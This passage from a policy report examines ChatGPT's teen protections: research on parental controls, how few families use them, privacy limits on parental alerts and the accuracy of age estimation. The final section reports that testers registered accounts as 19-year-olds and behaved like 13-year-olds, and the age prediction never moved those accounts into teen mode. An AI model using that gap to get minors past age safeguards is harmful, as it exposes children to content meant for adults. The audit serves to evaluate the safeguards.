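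Savanta presents these findings as exploratory, and they do not establish cause. Households joined the group they felt most comfortable with, the researchers had no usage records, and the month included a school holiday. The findings still suggest that parents might find Quiet Hours on ChatGPT tolerable, and that teenagers might move some of their use to other hours or other services.

TikTok tested a default time limit that prompted teenagers after 60 minutes a day. Their average daily use fell from 108.5 minutes to 107, according to OPB's *States probed TikTok for years* (2024), which drew on internal documents in a state lawsuit. The company measured the feature's success partly by whether media coverage improved public trust. Kentucky's complaint alleges that TikTok planned to "revisit the design" if the prompts cut teenagers' use by more than 10%, according to ABC News' *TikTok was aware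 of risks kids and teens face on its platform*. The test suggests that a prompt teenagers can dismiss does very little, which is discouraging for ChatGPT's break reminders.

Better evidence on time limits should arrive in 2027. Bradford Teaching Hospitals' *The IRL Trial* (2026), a trial registry entry, describes a plan to recruit 4,500 pupils aged 12 to 15 and randomly assign whole school year groups. Half will use an app that limits social media to an hour a day and blocks it from 9pm to 7am, and the others will use the same app with only the tracking switched on. The trial will last six weeks, and its main outcome is anxiety. Assigning whole year groups together should mean fewer pupils are cut off while their friends keep using social media. According to Bradford Research's *Bradford will be the site of the world's first major trial*, the team calls it the first trial anywhere of social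 media limits among healthy teenagers.

Another British trial will give phones with blocking technology to about 200 children at risk of grooming, according to SocialCareToday's *Two hundred vulnerable children to take part in online grooming trial* (August 2026). There is still no randomised trial of home internet filters, only the surveys by Przybylski and Nash.

### Why nobody has tested the chatbot controls this way

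Nobody has published a randomised trial of a chatbot's parental controls, or a study that followed teenagers before and after their parents switched the controls on. Testers have compared ChatGPT's replies before and after its teen mode launched, but no families took part.

One obstacle is access to data. Torney and Radesky point out in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* that outsiders can't see how many families have linked accounts, how long alerts take to reach parents, or how often the system fails to send one. OpenAI could presumably answer the first two questions from its own records. Yap and colleagues warn that companies may resist rigorous testing, and the TikTok case shows that a company can run a good experiment without sharing the results.

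The product also changes faster than a trial can run. Suppose researchers had begun a year-long trial when ChatGPT's parental controls launched in September 2025. Age prediction would have arrived in the fourth month. In July 2026 OpenAI widened the alerts to cover other urgent situations, such as a ban on the teenager's account for violent activity. In August the content protections became the default for all teenagers, including those in the comparison group. By the end of the trial, both groups would have had much the same protection, and the controls under test would have changed.

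The hardest obstacle is ethical. A standard trial of suicide alerts would switch them off for half the teenagers taking part, and one of those teenagers might die after a conversation that would have triggered an alert to a parent. There is a reasonable argument for running the trial anyway, because uncertainty normally justifies a trial and nobody knows whether the alerts help. They could make things worse if a parent reacts with anger. But no company already facing lawsuits over suicides is likely to accept that argument, and few ethics committees would.

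### How many teenagers a trial would need

Even without these obstacles, a trial that counts crises would have to be large because crises are rare. Suppose that 1% of teenagers have a serious crisis in a given year and that a control halves this to 0.5%. Both figures are illustrative, and the second is optimistic. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, which they call 80% power, and accept a 5% risk of finding an effect that isn't there. The number of teenagers needed in each group is then:

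n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the crisis rate without the control and p₂ the rate with it. The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With the illustrative rates:

n = 7.84 × (0.0099 + 0.004975) ÷ 0.000025 ≈ 4,665

That is about 4,700 teenagers in each group, or 9,400 in total, followed for a year. The result would depend on about 47 crises in one group and 23 in the other.

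This calculation assumes that every family in the first group uses the control. If only 15% do, as in Chile, the crisis rate across the group falls from 1% to 0.925%, and by the same formula the trial would need about 266,000 teenagers per group. No university could recruit that many families. OpenAI might have enough teenage accounts, but it would see only the crises that came up in conversation with ChatGPT.

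The Bradford trial can work with 4,500 pupils because each has an anxiety score and so adds information. A chatbot trial could likewise measure a common outcome, such as sleep or late-night use, but it would then provide little evidence about the rare events the alerts are designed for.

### Designs that would work

A staggered roll-out avoids most of the ethical problem, because everyone gets the protection in the end. When OpenAI added alerts about eating disorders, for example, it could have switched them on in randomly chosen regions first and in the others two months later. Researchers could then have compared the regions during the gap. Two months is too short to count crises, but long enough to see whether parents received alerts, whether teenagers unlinked their accounts and whether they used the chatbot less. Researchers need to measure any outcome before the change as well as after.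 *UK Under-16 Social Media Ban* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that funders in Britain have planned for this with the coming limits on social media for under-16s, and that 10 projects will follow more than 300,000 young people.

A company could randomly assign the default for settings that are more about convenience than safety. Half of new teenage accounts might start with Quiet Hours from 11pm and half without, and families in either group could change the setting. Nobody would lose a protection, and the comparison would show how much a default matters when most people never change it. The British government's plan for a voluntary overnight curfew for older teenagers, which Euronews' *UK unveils plans for voluntary overnight social media curfew for older teens* (2026) covered in July, could be tested the same way. But ChatGPT's records can't show whether a teenager moved to another chatbot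 at 11pm, so researchers would also need to survey the teenagers.

Companies could also randomly choose which parents get a message explaining how to link accounts, much as Gallego and colleagues randomised their offer of help. This would show whether a simple message raises uptake, and the other parents could still link accounts on their own.

Audits are the most practical way to test the alerts themselves. Testers can check each step of an alert separately by staging conversations on linked accounts. As a hypothetical example, if the software flags 80% of dangerous conversations, reviewers pass on 90% of those, and parents read 70% of the messages within an hour, only about half of the dangerous conversations reach a parent in time. An audit would find the weakest step, and the company could fix it without waiting a year for a trial.

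Audits also need far fewer cases. With 200 staged conversations, testers could estimate the share that produce an alert to within about seven percentage points. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of OpenAI's Parental Control System* (Ersoz, Afroogh and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of ChatGPT's controls, so the method is workable. An audit cannot show what happens after a parent reads the alert. The only experimental hint about that comes from the Chilean study, in which some parents talked to their children and others punished them.

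## Whether families use parental controls, and what they say about them

Trials and audits test controls that somebody has already switched on, but many families never switch them on. In the Chilean trial, only about 15% of parents accepted free help installing the software. The few records that social media companies have released show that a far smaller share of eligible families switch a control on and keep it on.

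### Uptake on social media and devices

After the US Senate Judiciary Committee questioned the heads of five social media companies about child safety in January 2024, senators asked them in writing how many teenagers had linked their accounts to a parent's. Spiegel (2024), in *Questions for the Record for Mr. Evan Spiegel*, reported that about 400,000 teenagers on Snapchat had linked with about 200,000 parents. Snapchat then had about 60 million daily users aged 13 to 17, so at most 0.7% of them had a linked parent. Citron (2024), in *Questions for the Record*, reported 15,500 linked under-18s on Discord, a chat service popular with gamers. Discord had about 2.7 million monthly users under 18 in the United States alone, according to *Fewer than 1% of parents use social media tools*, an NBC News article from March 2024, so no more than 0.6% of its under-18 users were linked to a parent.

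Those figures are nearly three years old, and Discord had launched its tool only the summer before. Uptake may have risen since, but it would need to have risen more than tenfold to reach one teenager in ten.

According to Citron's answers, about 278,000 American under-18s on Discord, or roughly one in ten, changed at least one default privacy setting during 2023. So a teenager was much more likely to change a setting alone than to have a parent supervising, and most did neither.

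The senators also asked for evidence that the companies' parental controls worked. Spiegel listed focus groups, meetings with experts and surveys of what parents and teenagers thought of the tools. Citron described how well Discord detects images of child sexual abuse. Neither provided data on whether teenagers with a linked parent were safer.

The usual figure for Instagram has a weaker basis. The California State Assembly's background paper states that fewer than 10% of teen accounts had supervision switched on by the end of 2022. That figure comes from The Washington Post's *Meta says its parental controls protect kids. But hardly anyone uses them* (2024), which attributes it to people who spoke anonymously, according to the passage quoted in Social Media Today. It is also imprecise, since "less than 10 percent" could mean 9% or 1%.

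Meta has since said that the number of American teenagers under supervision on Instagram more than doubled in a year (Mathur, 2026, *Meta gives parents more visibility into teens' Instagram algorithms*). But Meta has not disclosed what percentage of parents use its controls, according to Value The Markets' *Instagram's 'deliberate design choices' make it unsafe for teens despite Meta promises*. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether supervision doubled from, say, 2% or 20%.

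Parents report much higher use of device controls. The Family Online Safety Institute (FOSI), a non-profit whose members include Snap, surveyed 1,000 American children aged 10 to 17 and 1,000 of their parents in February and March 2025 for *Connected and Protected* (2025). About half of the parents used controls on tablets, 47% on smartphones and 35% on games consoles, according to FOSI's *Parental Controls for Online Safety are Underutilized, New Study Finds* (2025). TikTok paid for part of the study, though FOSI told Fortune (2025) that TikTok had no influence on the research.

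The gap between 47% and under 1% probably has several causes. A phone's controls cover every app, and a parent can set them up before handing the phone over, whereas linking on Snapchat or Discord covers one app and needs the teenager's cooperation. FOSI's sample also included 10- to 12-year-olds, whose parents tend to be stricter. Parents may also overstate what they do, or not know what controls they have. In the 2017 British interviews by Przybylski and Nash, almost a quarter of parents could not say whether their home had an internet filter.

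### Linked chatbot accounts

OpenAI has not published how many families have linked ChatGPT accounts, and no figure seems to exist for any other chatbot. The company released its first report on teenagers' use in October 2026. According to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), a republished Reuters story, fewer than 2% of teenagers use ChatGPT for more than three hours at a stretch. In nearly half of the conversations where a break reminder appeared, the teenager took a break or ended the chat within five minutes.

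OpenAI offered the second figure as a sign that its measures work. The figure can't show that without a comparison, because many of those conversations would have ended within five minutes anyway. OpenAI can count who stopped after a reminder, so it can also count linked accounts, but it has chosen not to report that number.

There is no figure for the share of families that have linked accounts on AI chatbots. The best guide is the record of Snapchat and Discord, where linking also depends on both the parent and the teenager. Publicity about the deaths of Adam Raine and Sewell Setzer may have made parents keener to link than they were on Snapchat, but many parents don't know that their teenager uses a chatbot. A share between 1% and 10% would fit those precedents, but that is a guess.

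Companies have tried to raise uptake by timing when they suggest parental controls. Since 2023 Instagram has suggested parental supervision to teenagers who have just blocked somebody, according to PBS's *Meta launches new parental supervision tools for Instagram* (2023). A chatbot could make a similar suggestion after a difficult conversation, but a teenager who confides in it to avoid telling a parent seems unlikely to accept.

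### What parents know about their teenagers' chatbot use

Parents won't link a teenager's chatbot account to their own if they don't know it exists. In a Pew survey reported by McClain and colleagues, 51% of parents thought their teenager used chatbots, 18% said theirs did not, and about three in ten were unsure.

The 13-point gap between the 51% of parents who said their teenager used chatbots and the 64% of teenagers who did understates the problem. At least 13 of every 64 teenage users, or about one in five, had a parent who did not know, and the share would be higher if any parents wrongly answered yes.

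The gap between teenagers' use of AI and their parents' awareness of it seems to be narrowing. *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots* (Driscoll, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier Common Sense Media survey in which 64% of parents did not know that their teenager had used generative AI, although the two surveys asked different questions. There is a similar gap for online risks in general. In a 2023 Microsoft survey that the California paper cites, 74% of teenagers reported meeting some risk online in the past year, while 62% of parents thought that their child had.

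Even parents who know that their teenager uses ChatGPT may not know what for. Most parents in the Pew survey were comfortable with chatbots for finding information or doing schoolwork, but only 18% would be happy for their teenager to get emotional support or advice from one. About one teenager in eight already uses chatbots this way, and some of their parents presumably believe the conversations are about homework. Roughly four in ten parents had never talked with their teenager about chatbots.

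### The chain behind a parental alert

A parental alert on ChatGPT works only if every step succeeds, from the parent learning that the control exists to the parent responding well to a message. OpenAI told Reuters that a new link between parent and teen accounts, and its alerts, can take hours to become active.

Grouping those steps into three makes the arithmetic simple:

crises in which the alert helps = share of teenagers linked × share of crises detected and reported × share of parents who respond usefully

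If, for illustration, 10% of teenagers in crisis have a linked parent, 50% of those parents receive an alert, and 60% of the alerted parents do something that helps, then alerts help 3% of the teenagers. Nobody has measured any of these three rates for ChatGPT. Ten per cent is high compared with linking rates on Snapchat and Discord, and the Youth AI Safety Institute's testers received no alerts from more than a dozen newly linked accounts.

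Changing one value at a time shows where the losses are. All of the figures below are illustrative.

| Scenario | Linked | Detected and reported | Useful response | Crises helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10% | 50% | 60% | 3% |
| Detection never fails | 10% | 100% | 60% | 6% |
| Every alerted parent responds well | 10% | 50% | 100% | 5% |
| Uptake like Snapchat's or Discord's | 1% | 50% | 60% | 0.3% |
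| Half of families link | 50% | 50% | 60% | 15% |

Perfect software would only double the benefit, and alerts can help only families that have linked their accounts. Uptake is therefore the step with the most room for improvement, and the one for which OpenAI has released no figures.

The calculation assumes that teenagers in crisis are as likely as others to have a linked parent. They may be less likely, since teenagers who are hiding something may refuse to link, or may unlink as things get worse. If only 5% of those in crisis had a linked parent, the share helped by alerts would fall to 1.5%. But worried parents are more likely to link accounts, which may explain Meta's internal finding that supervised teenagers had more problems with Instagram. If 20% of teenagers in crisis had a linked parent, alerts would help 6% of them.

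A default protection depends on fewer steps. Suppose, again for illustration, that the age check recognises 80% of teenagers, the chatbot gives a proper crisis referral in half of the crises, and one teenager in five acts on it. The referral then helps in 8% of crises. A phone number on a screen is weaker help than a parent who responds well, but the default reaches more teenagers in this example.

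### Families the controls don't reach

Linking takes time, and ChatGPT is one app of many. The California paper cites research in which teenagers used an average of 40 apps, each with its own controls or none. *Are online safety tools giving us false hope?* (2025) describes an attempt by Parent Zone, a British organisation that advises families on digital life, to switch on every safety tool on eight popular services. It took an average of 79 minutes per service, or about ten and a half hours in total. Facebook and Instagram had 61 tools between them, and 29% of all the tools had changed within a year. Few parents would want every tool, and the research predates Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023, so the numbers are a rough guide. But because the tools changed so often, even parents who had set everything up would have had to check the settings again a year later.

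Linking ChatGPT also does nothing about Gemini, and a parent whose teenager uses both has to learn two systems.

Parents need skill as well as time to use controls. FOSI suggests that parents neglect controls because they are hard to work out. Stephen Balkam, who heads the organisation, told Fortune that in an earlier survey many parents admitted asking their children for help setting up controls. A 15-year-old who configures the parent's side of a linked account knows what it covers, and may also decide whether it stays on.

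These burdens fall unequally by income. In the Pew survey, 56% of parents in higher-income households had talked with their teenager about chatbots, compared with 43% in households earning under $30,000 a year. Three in ten lower-income parents were comfortable with the riskiest use, a teenager getting emotional support from a chatbot, and this was a larger share than among middle- and upper-income parents. They may have fewer alternatives, since therapy, unlike a chatbot, usually costs money. Parents who are comfortable with this use have less reason to look for an alert about it.

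The California paper also cites a 2023 study by Pengfei Zhao, Natalie Bazarova and Natercia Valle, who described "digital parenting divides" in which better-resourced parents were better placed to use the most effective ways of guiding their children. If linking follows that pattern, alerts will mostly go to families in which an adult is already paying attention. Those alerts can still help, because attentive parents miss things too. But the average benefit will be smaller than a test on volunteers suggests, and the teenagers with the least support will benefit least.

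Some teenagers are in danger from a parent. Suppose a girl tells ChatGPT that she has been cutting herself since her stepfather started hitting her. If he is the linked parent, the alert goes to him. OpenAI limits what an alert reveals, but he would still learn that she has been talking. She can decline the link or end it, but ChatGPT notifies the parent when a teenager unlinks, and a violent adult can insist on the link. Human reviewers could catch such a case only if she mentioned the violence in the conversation they read.

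Teenagers in foster care, or with a parent who is ill or absent, may have no adult to link accounts with. Getting more families to use parental controls does not help them. They need help that doesn't go through a parent, such as a crisis line or a school counsellor, and the chatbot has to offer it by default.

### What parents want from chatbot controls

In the most detailed study of parents' wishes, Driscoll and colleagues interviewed 24 American parents of children aged 6 to 18. The researchers used a language model to invent short exchanges between a child and a chatbot, and four other parents helped them choose 12 realistic ones, each with one question and one answer. In one, a child asks how to start a small fire in a bedroom without getting caught. In another, the child types "I love you". The researchers asked each parent whether the exchange was worrying, how the chatbot should have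 replied, and whether the parent would want to know about it.

Twenty of the 24 raised worries about the child's intentions. Many reacted more strongly to the child's question than to the chatbot's answer. They wanted the chatbot to find out why the child was asking, explain what was wrong with the idea and refer serious matters to a person. Several thought a flat refusal was a poor response because it didn't explore why the child had asked.

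Twenty parents wanted an alert when something worrying came up, thirteen wanted to read full transcripts afterwards, and eight wanted summaries. Some asked for more than one of these. Only one wanted to sit beside the child throughout. Parents of older children asked for transcripts less often and tended to prefer alerts.

These answers support the general design of ChatGPT's controls, which send alerts while keeping conversations private. But OpenAI notifies parents only in limited high-risk situations, and these parents wanted alerts about much more. None of the 12 exchanges concerned suicide or an eating disorder, yet the parents wanted to hear about many of them. A parent who links an account expecting to hear about a cruel joke or a question about picking locks will hear nothing, and may assume that all is well.

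Parents may also ask for controls in an interview that they would not use. The parents in this study wanted controls that adapt to each child's age and personality and to the family's values. That means more settings, and the Parent Zone research suggests that families already have more than they can manage. The parents were also unusually familiar with chatbots. Sixteen of the 24 used them regularly, and of the 21 whose children had used one, 11 had monitored that use or adjusted the settings. The researchers recruited partly around a university campus and interviewed no teenagers.

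### What teenagers say about being watched

Evidence on teenagers' views comes mostly from research on monitoring apps, which parents install on a child's phone to read messages, track location or block other apps. In 2017 Pamela Wisniewski and colleagues examined 75 Android apps marketed as keeping teenagers safe. They sorted the features into those that gave parents control and those that helped teenagers manage themselves, for instance by noticing their own habits or getting help when something went wrong. Parental control accounted for 89% of the features, nearly all of it monitoring and restriction. Hardly any features helped parents and teenagers talk.

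ChatGPT's teen mode is a little more balanced by that measure, because break reminders and Study Mode are supposed to help teenagers manage their own use.

A year later Arup Kumar Ghosh, Wisniewski and other colleagues analysed 736 reviews of 37 such apps that children and teenagers had posted on Google Play. Of those reviews, 76% gave a single star. The young reviewers complained that the apps were too restrictive, invaded their privacy and damaged their relationship with their parents. The California paper reports that 76% of "kids" gave the apps one star, but the figure is a share of reviews, not of all children who used the apps. People who write reviews are often angry, and a teenager who barely noticed the app would have had no reason to post. The reviews are good evidence of why some teenagers resent the apps, but weak evidence of how many do.

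In a separate 2018 survey of 215 parents and their teenagers, Ghosh and colleagues found that parents who allowed their teenagers the least independence were the most likely to use monitoring apps. Some of the resentment in the reviews may therefore be more about strict parents than about software.

The California paper also cites Ofcom, the British communications regulator, for a finding that 40% of teenagers had taken steps to evade parental supervision and 68% knew how to. Those steps could be anything from deleting a message to using a second phone, so the figure doesn't show that 40% had got around a parental control. The paper cites researchers who found parental control apps "no different from stalkerware", which is software that people use to spy on a partner, but University College London's announcement of that research was about unofficial apps. ChatGPT's controls are more open,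 since the teenager has to accept the link and can see that it exists.

In the review by Stoilova and colleagues, some families reported distrust and conflict even over controls that everyone knew about. According to the California paper, the effects can be especially strong for lesbian, gay, bisexual and transgender teenagers who rely on support online. A boy who has told nobody that he is gay may ask a chatbot how other people came out to their parents. If his father reads the transcript, he finds out before the boy has decided to tell him, which in some homes puts the boy at risk. Even a list of topics could reveal that he is gay. Snap's research for its Family Center reached a similar conclusion, and Spiegel told the senators that the company had tried to limit invasive features and allow for differences between families, including those from marginalised groups.

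A few of the parents whom Driscoll and colleagues interviewed brought up their children's privacy without being asked. Some planned to monitor less so that an older child could ask a chatbot about something sensitive without expecting a parent to read it. Others thought safety had to come first.

### Alerts limited to emergencies

The privacy objection is strong against transcripts and fairly strong against topic lists like Meta's, which covers the past seven days. It is much weaker against an alert sent only when a teenager's life or health seems to be in immediate danger. A good therapist keeps a teenager's secrets but will break confidence to prevent a suicide. Most people think that is the right rule, and teenagers can understand it in advance.

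Under such a rule, the boy's questions about coming out stay private, as do questions about sex, religion or a quarrel at home. Instagram similarly alerts supervising parents when a teenager repeatedly searches for terms related to suicide or self-harm within a short period. A single search, which might be for a school essay, doesn't trigger an alert.

Because crises are rare, even a narrow rule for alerting parents can produce mostly false alarms if the software wrongly flags a small share of other teenagers. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 of 100,000 linked teenagers have a crisis, and that the software flags half of them but also wrongly flags 1% of the other 99,000. It then flags 500 real crises and 990 false ones, so two of every three alerts would needlessly expose a teenager's private conversation. If human reviewers pass on 90% of the real cases and reject 90% of the false ones,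 parents receive 450 correct alerts and 99 mistaken ones, so about four in five are right. Human review can therefore protect privacy, even though it means that a stranger reads the conversation.

Alerts might also silence the teenagers who most need to talk. A girl who knows that ChatGPT may contact her mother might not mention suicide, or might turn to a chatbot that won't tell anyone. Nobody has measured how often this happens. The risk is a reason to keep the rule for sending alerts narrow and to explain it clearly when the accounts are linked, because a teenager who expects every complaint to reach a parent will hold back more than one who knows what triggers an alert.

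It is also a reason to give teenagers some say in who gets the message. A service could let them name a second trusted adult, such as an aunt or a school counsellor, and could tell them when it has sent an alert, unless the reviewers think telling them would add to the danger. A second contact would help teenagers with a violent parent, so long as the parent could not see or change the choice. It might also make linking easier to accept. Similarly, some parents in the study by Driscoll and colleagues asked for chatbots to suggest helplines and school counsellors to children who were reluctant to approach their parents.

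## How accurately age checks tell minors from adults

A teen mode helps a teenager only if the company knows that the account belongs to one. Judging an age check requires knowing both how many minors it misses and how many adults it mistakes for minors, because a check could avoid one of these errors entirely by treating every user as a minor or every user as an adult.

### Stated ages

Testers from the Youth AI Safety Institute opened ChatGPT accounts with stated ages from 13 to 19, and OpenAI never asked them for proof of age.

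Self-declaration collects almost no data. It rarely misclassifies adults as minors, since few adults have a reason to understate their age. It misses more minors when more of them want to lie, and a stricter teen mode gives them more reason to.

OpenAI puts anyone who gives an age between 13 and 17 straight into the teen mode, so its other checks matter mainly for minors who have claimed to be adults.

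### Documents

According to OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, a company called Persona checks documents for ChatGPT. The user photographs a passport, driving licence or other government ID that shows their name, date of birth and face. Persona checks the date and compares the photo with a live selfie.

A document check establishes a user's age exactly, even for someone who turns 18 tomorrow, if the document is genuine and belongs to the user. Errors come from borrowed or forged documents, blurred photos and selfies that fail to match. The bigger problem is people without photo ID, including many 13-year-olds. Document checks therefore suit an age limit of 18, where only adults have to show ID, much better than a limit of 13 or 16.

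### Estimating age from a face

Age estimation software predicts a person's age from a selfie, using patterns learned from photos of people whose ages are known. The service compares the estimate with a cut-off age and can then delete the photo. Unlike face recognition, the software doesn't need to identify the person. A few companies estimate age from voices or hand movements instead, but these methods are less developed.

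The usual measure of accuracy is the mean absolute error, which is the average gap between the estimated age and the true one. An error of two or three years sounds small, but it matters a great deal close to an age limit. A worked example shows how much. It assumes that errors follow a bell curve centred on the true age, with a standard deviation of 3 years. About two-thirds of estimates then fall within 3 years of the truth, and the mean absolute error is about 2.4 years, which is close to what the best software achieves on young adults. The share of people who pass a cut-off is:

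share who pass = 1 − Φ((cut-off − true age) ÷ 3)

Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations above the mean. For a 17-year-old and a limit of 18, the result is 1 − Φ(0.33), or 37%.

| True age | Mistake | Cut-off at 18 | Cut-off at 21 | Cut-off at 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Passes as an adult | 16% | 2% | Under 0.1% |
| 17 | Passes as an adult | 37% | 9% | 0.4% |
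| 20 | Refused as a minor | 25% | 63% | 95% |
| 25 | Refused as a minor | 1% | 9% | 50% |

Moving the cut-off from 18 to 21 stops most 17-year-olds from passing but also refuses about 63% of 20-year-olds. Even if better software halved the standard deviation to 1.5 years, a quarter of 17-year-olds would still pass a cut-off of 18.

Services deal with this by treating estimates within a range around the limit, called a buffer, as uncertain. For an 18 limit, the Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part D Age Estimation* (2025) gives the example of admitting people who look 21 or over, refusing those who look under 15 and sending everyone in between to another check, such as a document. With the same 3-year errors, this would send most people near the limit to the other check, including 66% of 17-year-olds and 58% of 20-year-olds. It would admit 9% of 17-year-olds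 and refuse 25%, and it would admit 37% of 20-year-olds and refuse 5%.

### The American tests

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the main public test of software that estimates age from photos. It tests algorithms submitted by developers on about eleven million photos from visa applications, arrests, border crossings and immigration offices. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024), in its August 2025 update, covers 33 algorithms. On immigration-office photos of people aged 18 to 24, the best algorithm was off by an average of 2.2 years and the worst by 5.9.

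An average error doesn't show how many minors would pass, so NIST also tests the Challenge 25 rule, which shops use when selling alcohol. Anyone who looks 25 or over passes, and everyone else has to show proof of age. The best algorithm judged 1.9% of 17-year-olds to be 25 or over, the median one 7.8% and the worst 52%. The best algorithms made this mistake with 0.1% of 14-year-olds.

The bell curve in the worked example predicts that only 0.4% of 17-year-olds would pass at a cut-off of 25, so real software makes large overestimates more often than this simple model predicts. This is partly because some people look old for their age. NIST ran the algorithms on 1,991 photos that the artist Noah Kalina took of himself over two decades. Most overestimated his age by several years, and their estimates varied from day to day. A teenager who looks older than average may therefore pass repeatedly,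 while one close to the cut-off may pass on a second try.

The NIST results also show what a higher cut-off costs adults. These are the results for the algorithm from Regula, one of the most accurate in that edition:

| Cut-off | Minors aged 13 to 17 who pass | Adults sent to a further check |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 2.1% | 6.9% |
| 25 | 0.3% | 12.6% |
| 28 | 0.1% | 19.0% |
| 31 | 0.1% | 25.5% |

The figures for minors are weighted averages in which older teenagers count for more. The adult figures weight every age from 18 to 71 equally, so they don't show how much more often people in their early twenties need a further check than older adults do. A 19-year-old nearly always needs one, while a 50-year-old almost never does.

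In the newest edition, from 15 May 2026, the lowest Challenge 25 error rate was 1.7%, for an algorithm from the German company Dermalog, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. The article gives no age group for that figure. Nine months earlier, the best algorithm's error rate for 17-year-olds was 1.9%. If the two figures are comparable, the best algorithms have improved only slightly.

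NIST's photos differ from the selfies a chatbot company would receive. Officials took most of them in fairly controlled conditions, and nobody in them was trying to look older. Algorithms did worse on the border photos, which were taken with webcams and had poorer contrast and people looking away from the camera. A selfie taken in a dim bedroom may be even harder to judge, although a service can ask for another.

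### The Australian trial

Australia's government tested more than 60 age-check technologies from 48 companies before the country's age limit on social media took effect, according to its *Albanese Government releases Age Assurance Technology Trial findings*. The Age Check Certification Scheme, a British company that certifies such products, ran the trial. Most of the face tests took place in schools, which makes them better evidence on teenagers than NIST's tests, which used mostly photos of adults.

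The best systems had a mean absolute error of 1.3 to 1.5 years. Averages across companies were much worse, as the share of young people who passed at each true age shows:

| True age | Passed a limit of 13 | Passed a limit of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 63% | 25% (all under 13) |
| 13 | 76% | 38% |
| 14 | 90% | 59% |
| 15 | 94% | 73% |
| 16 | 99% | 86% |
| 17 | 99% | 91% |

Even 45% of 10-year-olds passed the limit of 13. The results for 16 cover six companies, after the Age Check Certification Scheme had left out two that performed consistently badly, so the full average was worse. (The trial's written summary has lower refusal rates at some ages than its tables, which are the source of the figures here.)

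Random error alone can't explain results this poor. The average 15-year-old is about fifteen and a half, so with unbiased errors of 3 years, about 43% of 15-year-olds would pass a limit of 16. In the trial, 73% did. That pattern fits software that overestimates young teenagers' ages by about two years. A service can use a buffer to correct for this bias, but only if it has measured the bias.

The government's description of age assurance as practical and achievable is fair for a system with a buffer and a second check. But the Age Check Certification Scheme warns that software can't be expected to enforce an exact age limit. If a chatbot company used only a face check to enforce ChatGPT's minimum age of 13, and did no better than the companies in this trial, it would admit most 12-year-olds.

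### Differences by sex and skin tone

Most algorithms make more mistakes with girls than with boys. Under the Challenge 25 rule, 30 of the 33 algorithms NIST tested passed a larger share of girls aged 14 to 17 than of boys. The newest algorithm in that edition from Yoti, a British company, passed 5.6% of the girls and 0.8% of the boys. A girl who passes as 25 gets the adult version and loses the protections for teenagers.

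Hanaoka and colleagues compared people by six regions of birth, a rough stand-in for ethnicity. They didn't measure skin tone, arguing that recovering it from photos is unreliable and that the software responds to many other features, such as cheekbones and eyebrows. Among 17-year-olds, an Innovatrics algorithm passed 17% of women and 2% of men born in East Africa, compared with 2% of women and no men born in Eastern Europe. These groups are small, and the 17% figure has a margin of error of four percentage points, but the gap is far too large to be chance.

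The Australian trial found that minors with darker skin passed as adults more often. It also found that accuracy near the age limits was lower for female users, and that the photos companies had used to train their software included few Indigenous Australians. A Guardian analysis of the trial's data questioned the trial's broader claim that systems performed well across groups, according to Biometric Update's *Age assurance trial's statement on bias called into question in data analysis*. A spokesperson for Australia's online safety regulator told the publication that the software needed further training on ages 13 to 15 and on the country's range of ethnicities.

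The gaps between groups are narrowing. In NIST's February 2026 update, an algorithm from the American company ROC had a mean absolute error of 2.5 years for South Asian women, the lowest so far (Biometric Update, *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut*). A company can choose an algorithm with smaller gaps only if it checks the results for each group.

### Age prediction on ChatGPT

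OpenAI relies on age prediction for most users, using signals such as how long an account has existed and when its owner is active, rather than asking for a selfie or a document. The Australian government calls this kind of check age inference because it draws on existing information.

The software's age prediction can change as the account's history grows. If it indicates that an account registered to an adult may belong to a minor, OpenAI emails the user, shows a prompt in ChatGPT and moves the account into the teen mode, where it keeps working.

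An adult placed in the teen mode by mistake can appeal through Persona in the account settings. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government document or both. If it confirms that the user is 18 or over, OpenAI removes the teen protections and stops running age prediction on the account. OpenAI promised in *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) that misplaced users would "always have a fast, simple way" to appeal. But according to its help page, adults moved by an updated prediction can verify at any time, while for everyone else the option "varies by account".

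OpenAI's descriptions of the system give no error rate. The only public figure comes from a Wall Street Journal report on a plan to let adults generate erotic content. According to Keegan's summary of it in *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI*, the software had classed minors as adults about 12% of the time. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* reports that about 100 million people under 18 use ChatGPT each week. If the 12% applied to all of them, the software would class about 12 million minors as adults.

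The 12% figure is rough. It may describe an early version of the software, and the reports don't explain how OpenAI knew the true ages of the people it tested. If the figure covers only minors who claimed to be adults, the share of all minors missed is smaller, because those who give their real age go into the teen mode anyway. The figure also doesn't show how many adults the software misjudged. It certainly misjudged some, since TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* described adults who were stuck in the teen mode and unhappy about what they had to hand over to get out.

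### The test with accounts registered as 19

The Youth AI Safety Institute tried to trigger the age prediction by registering several accounts as belonging to 19-year-olds and then behaving like young adolescents. Over seven days, its testers sent about 1,000 different prompts in more than 160 new chats, during and after school hours. They wrote about starting puberty, locker combinations, summer camps, middle-school homework and needing a parent's permission or a lift.

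OpenAI's software did not move any of the accounts into the teen mode, even after testers told ChatGPT that they were 13 and in middle school. ChatGPT acknowledged that it was talking to a minor, and even stated the age correctly, but no extra safeguards or request for proof of age followed.

This result is hard to reconcile with a 12% miss rate. If the software caught 88% of minors, the chance that it would miss even three such accounts is 0.12 × 0.12 × 0.12, or about one in 600. The two figures may describe different situations, though. OpenAI's software considers how long an account has existed, and a week may be too short for it to reach a decision. The stated age of 19 also counted against treating the users as minors. And adults following a plan may not use a chatbot the way a 13-year-old does, whatever topics they choose.

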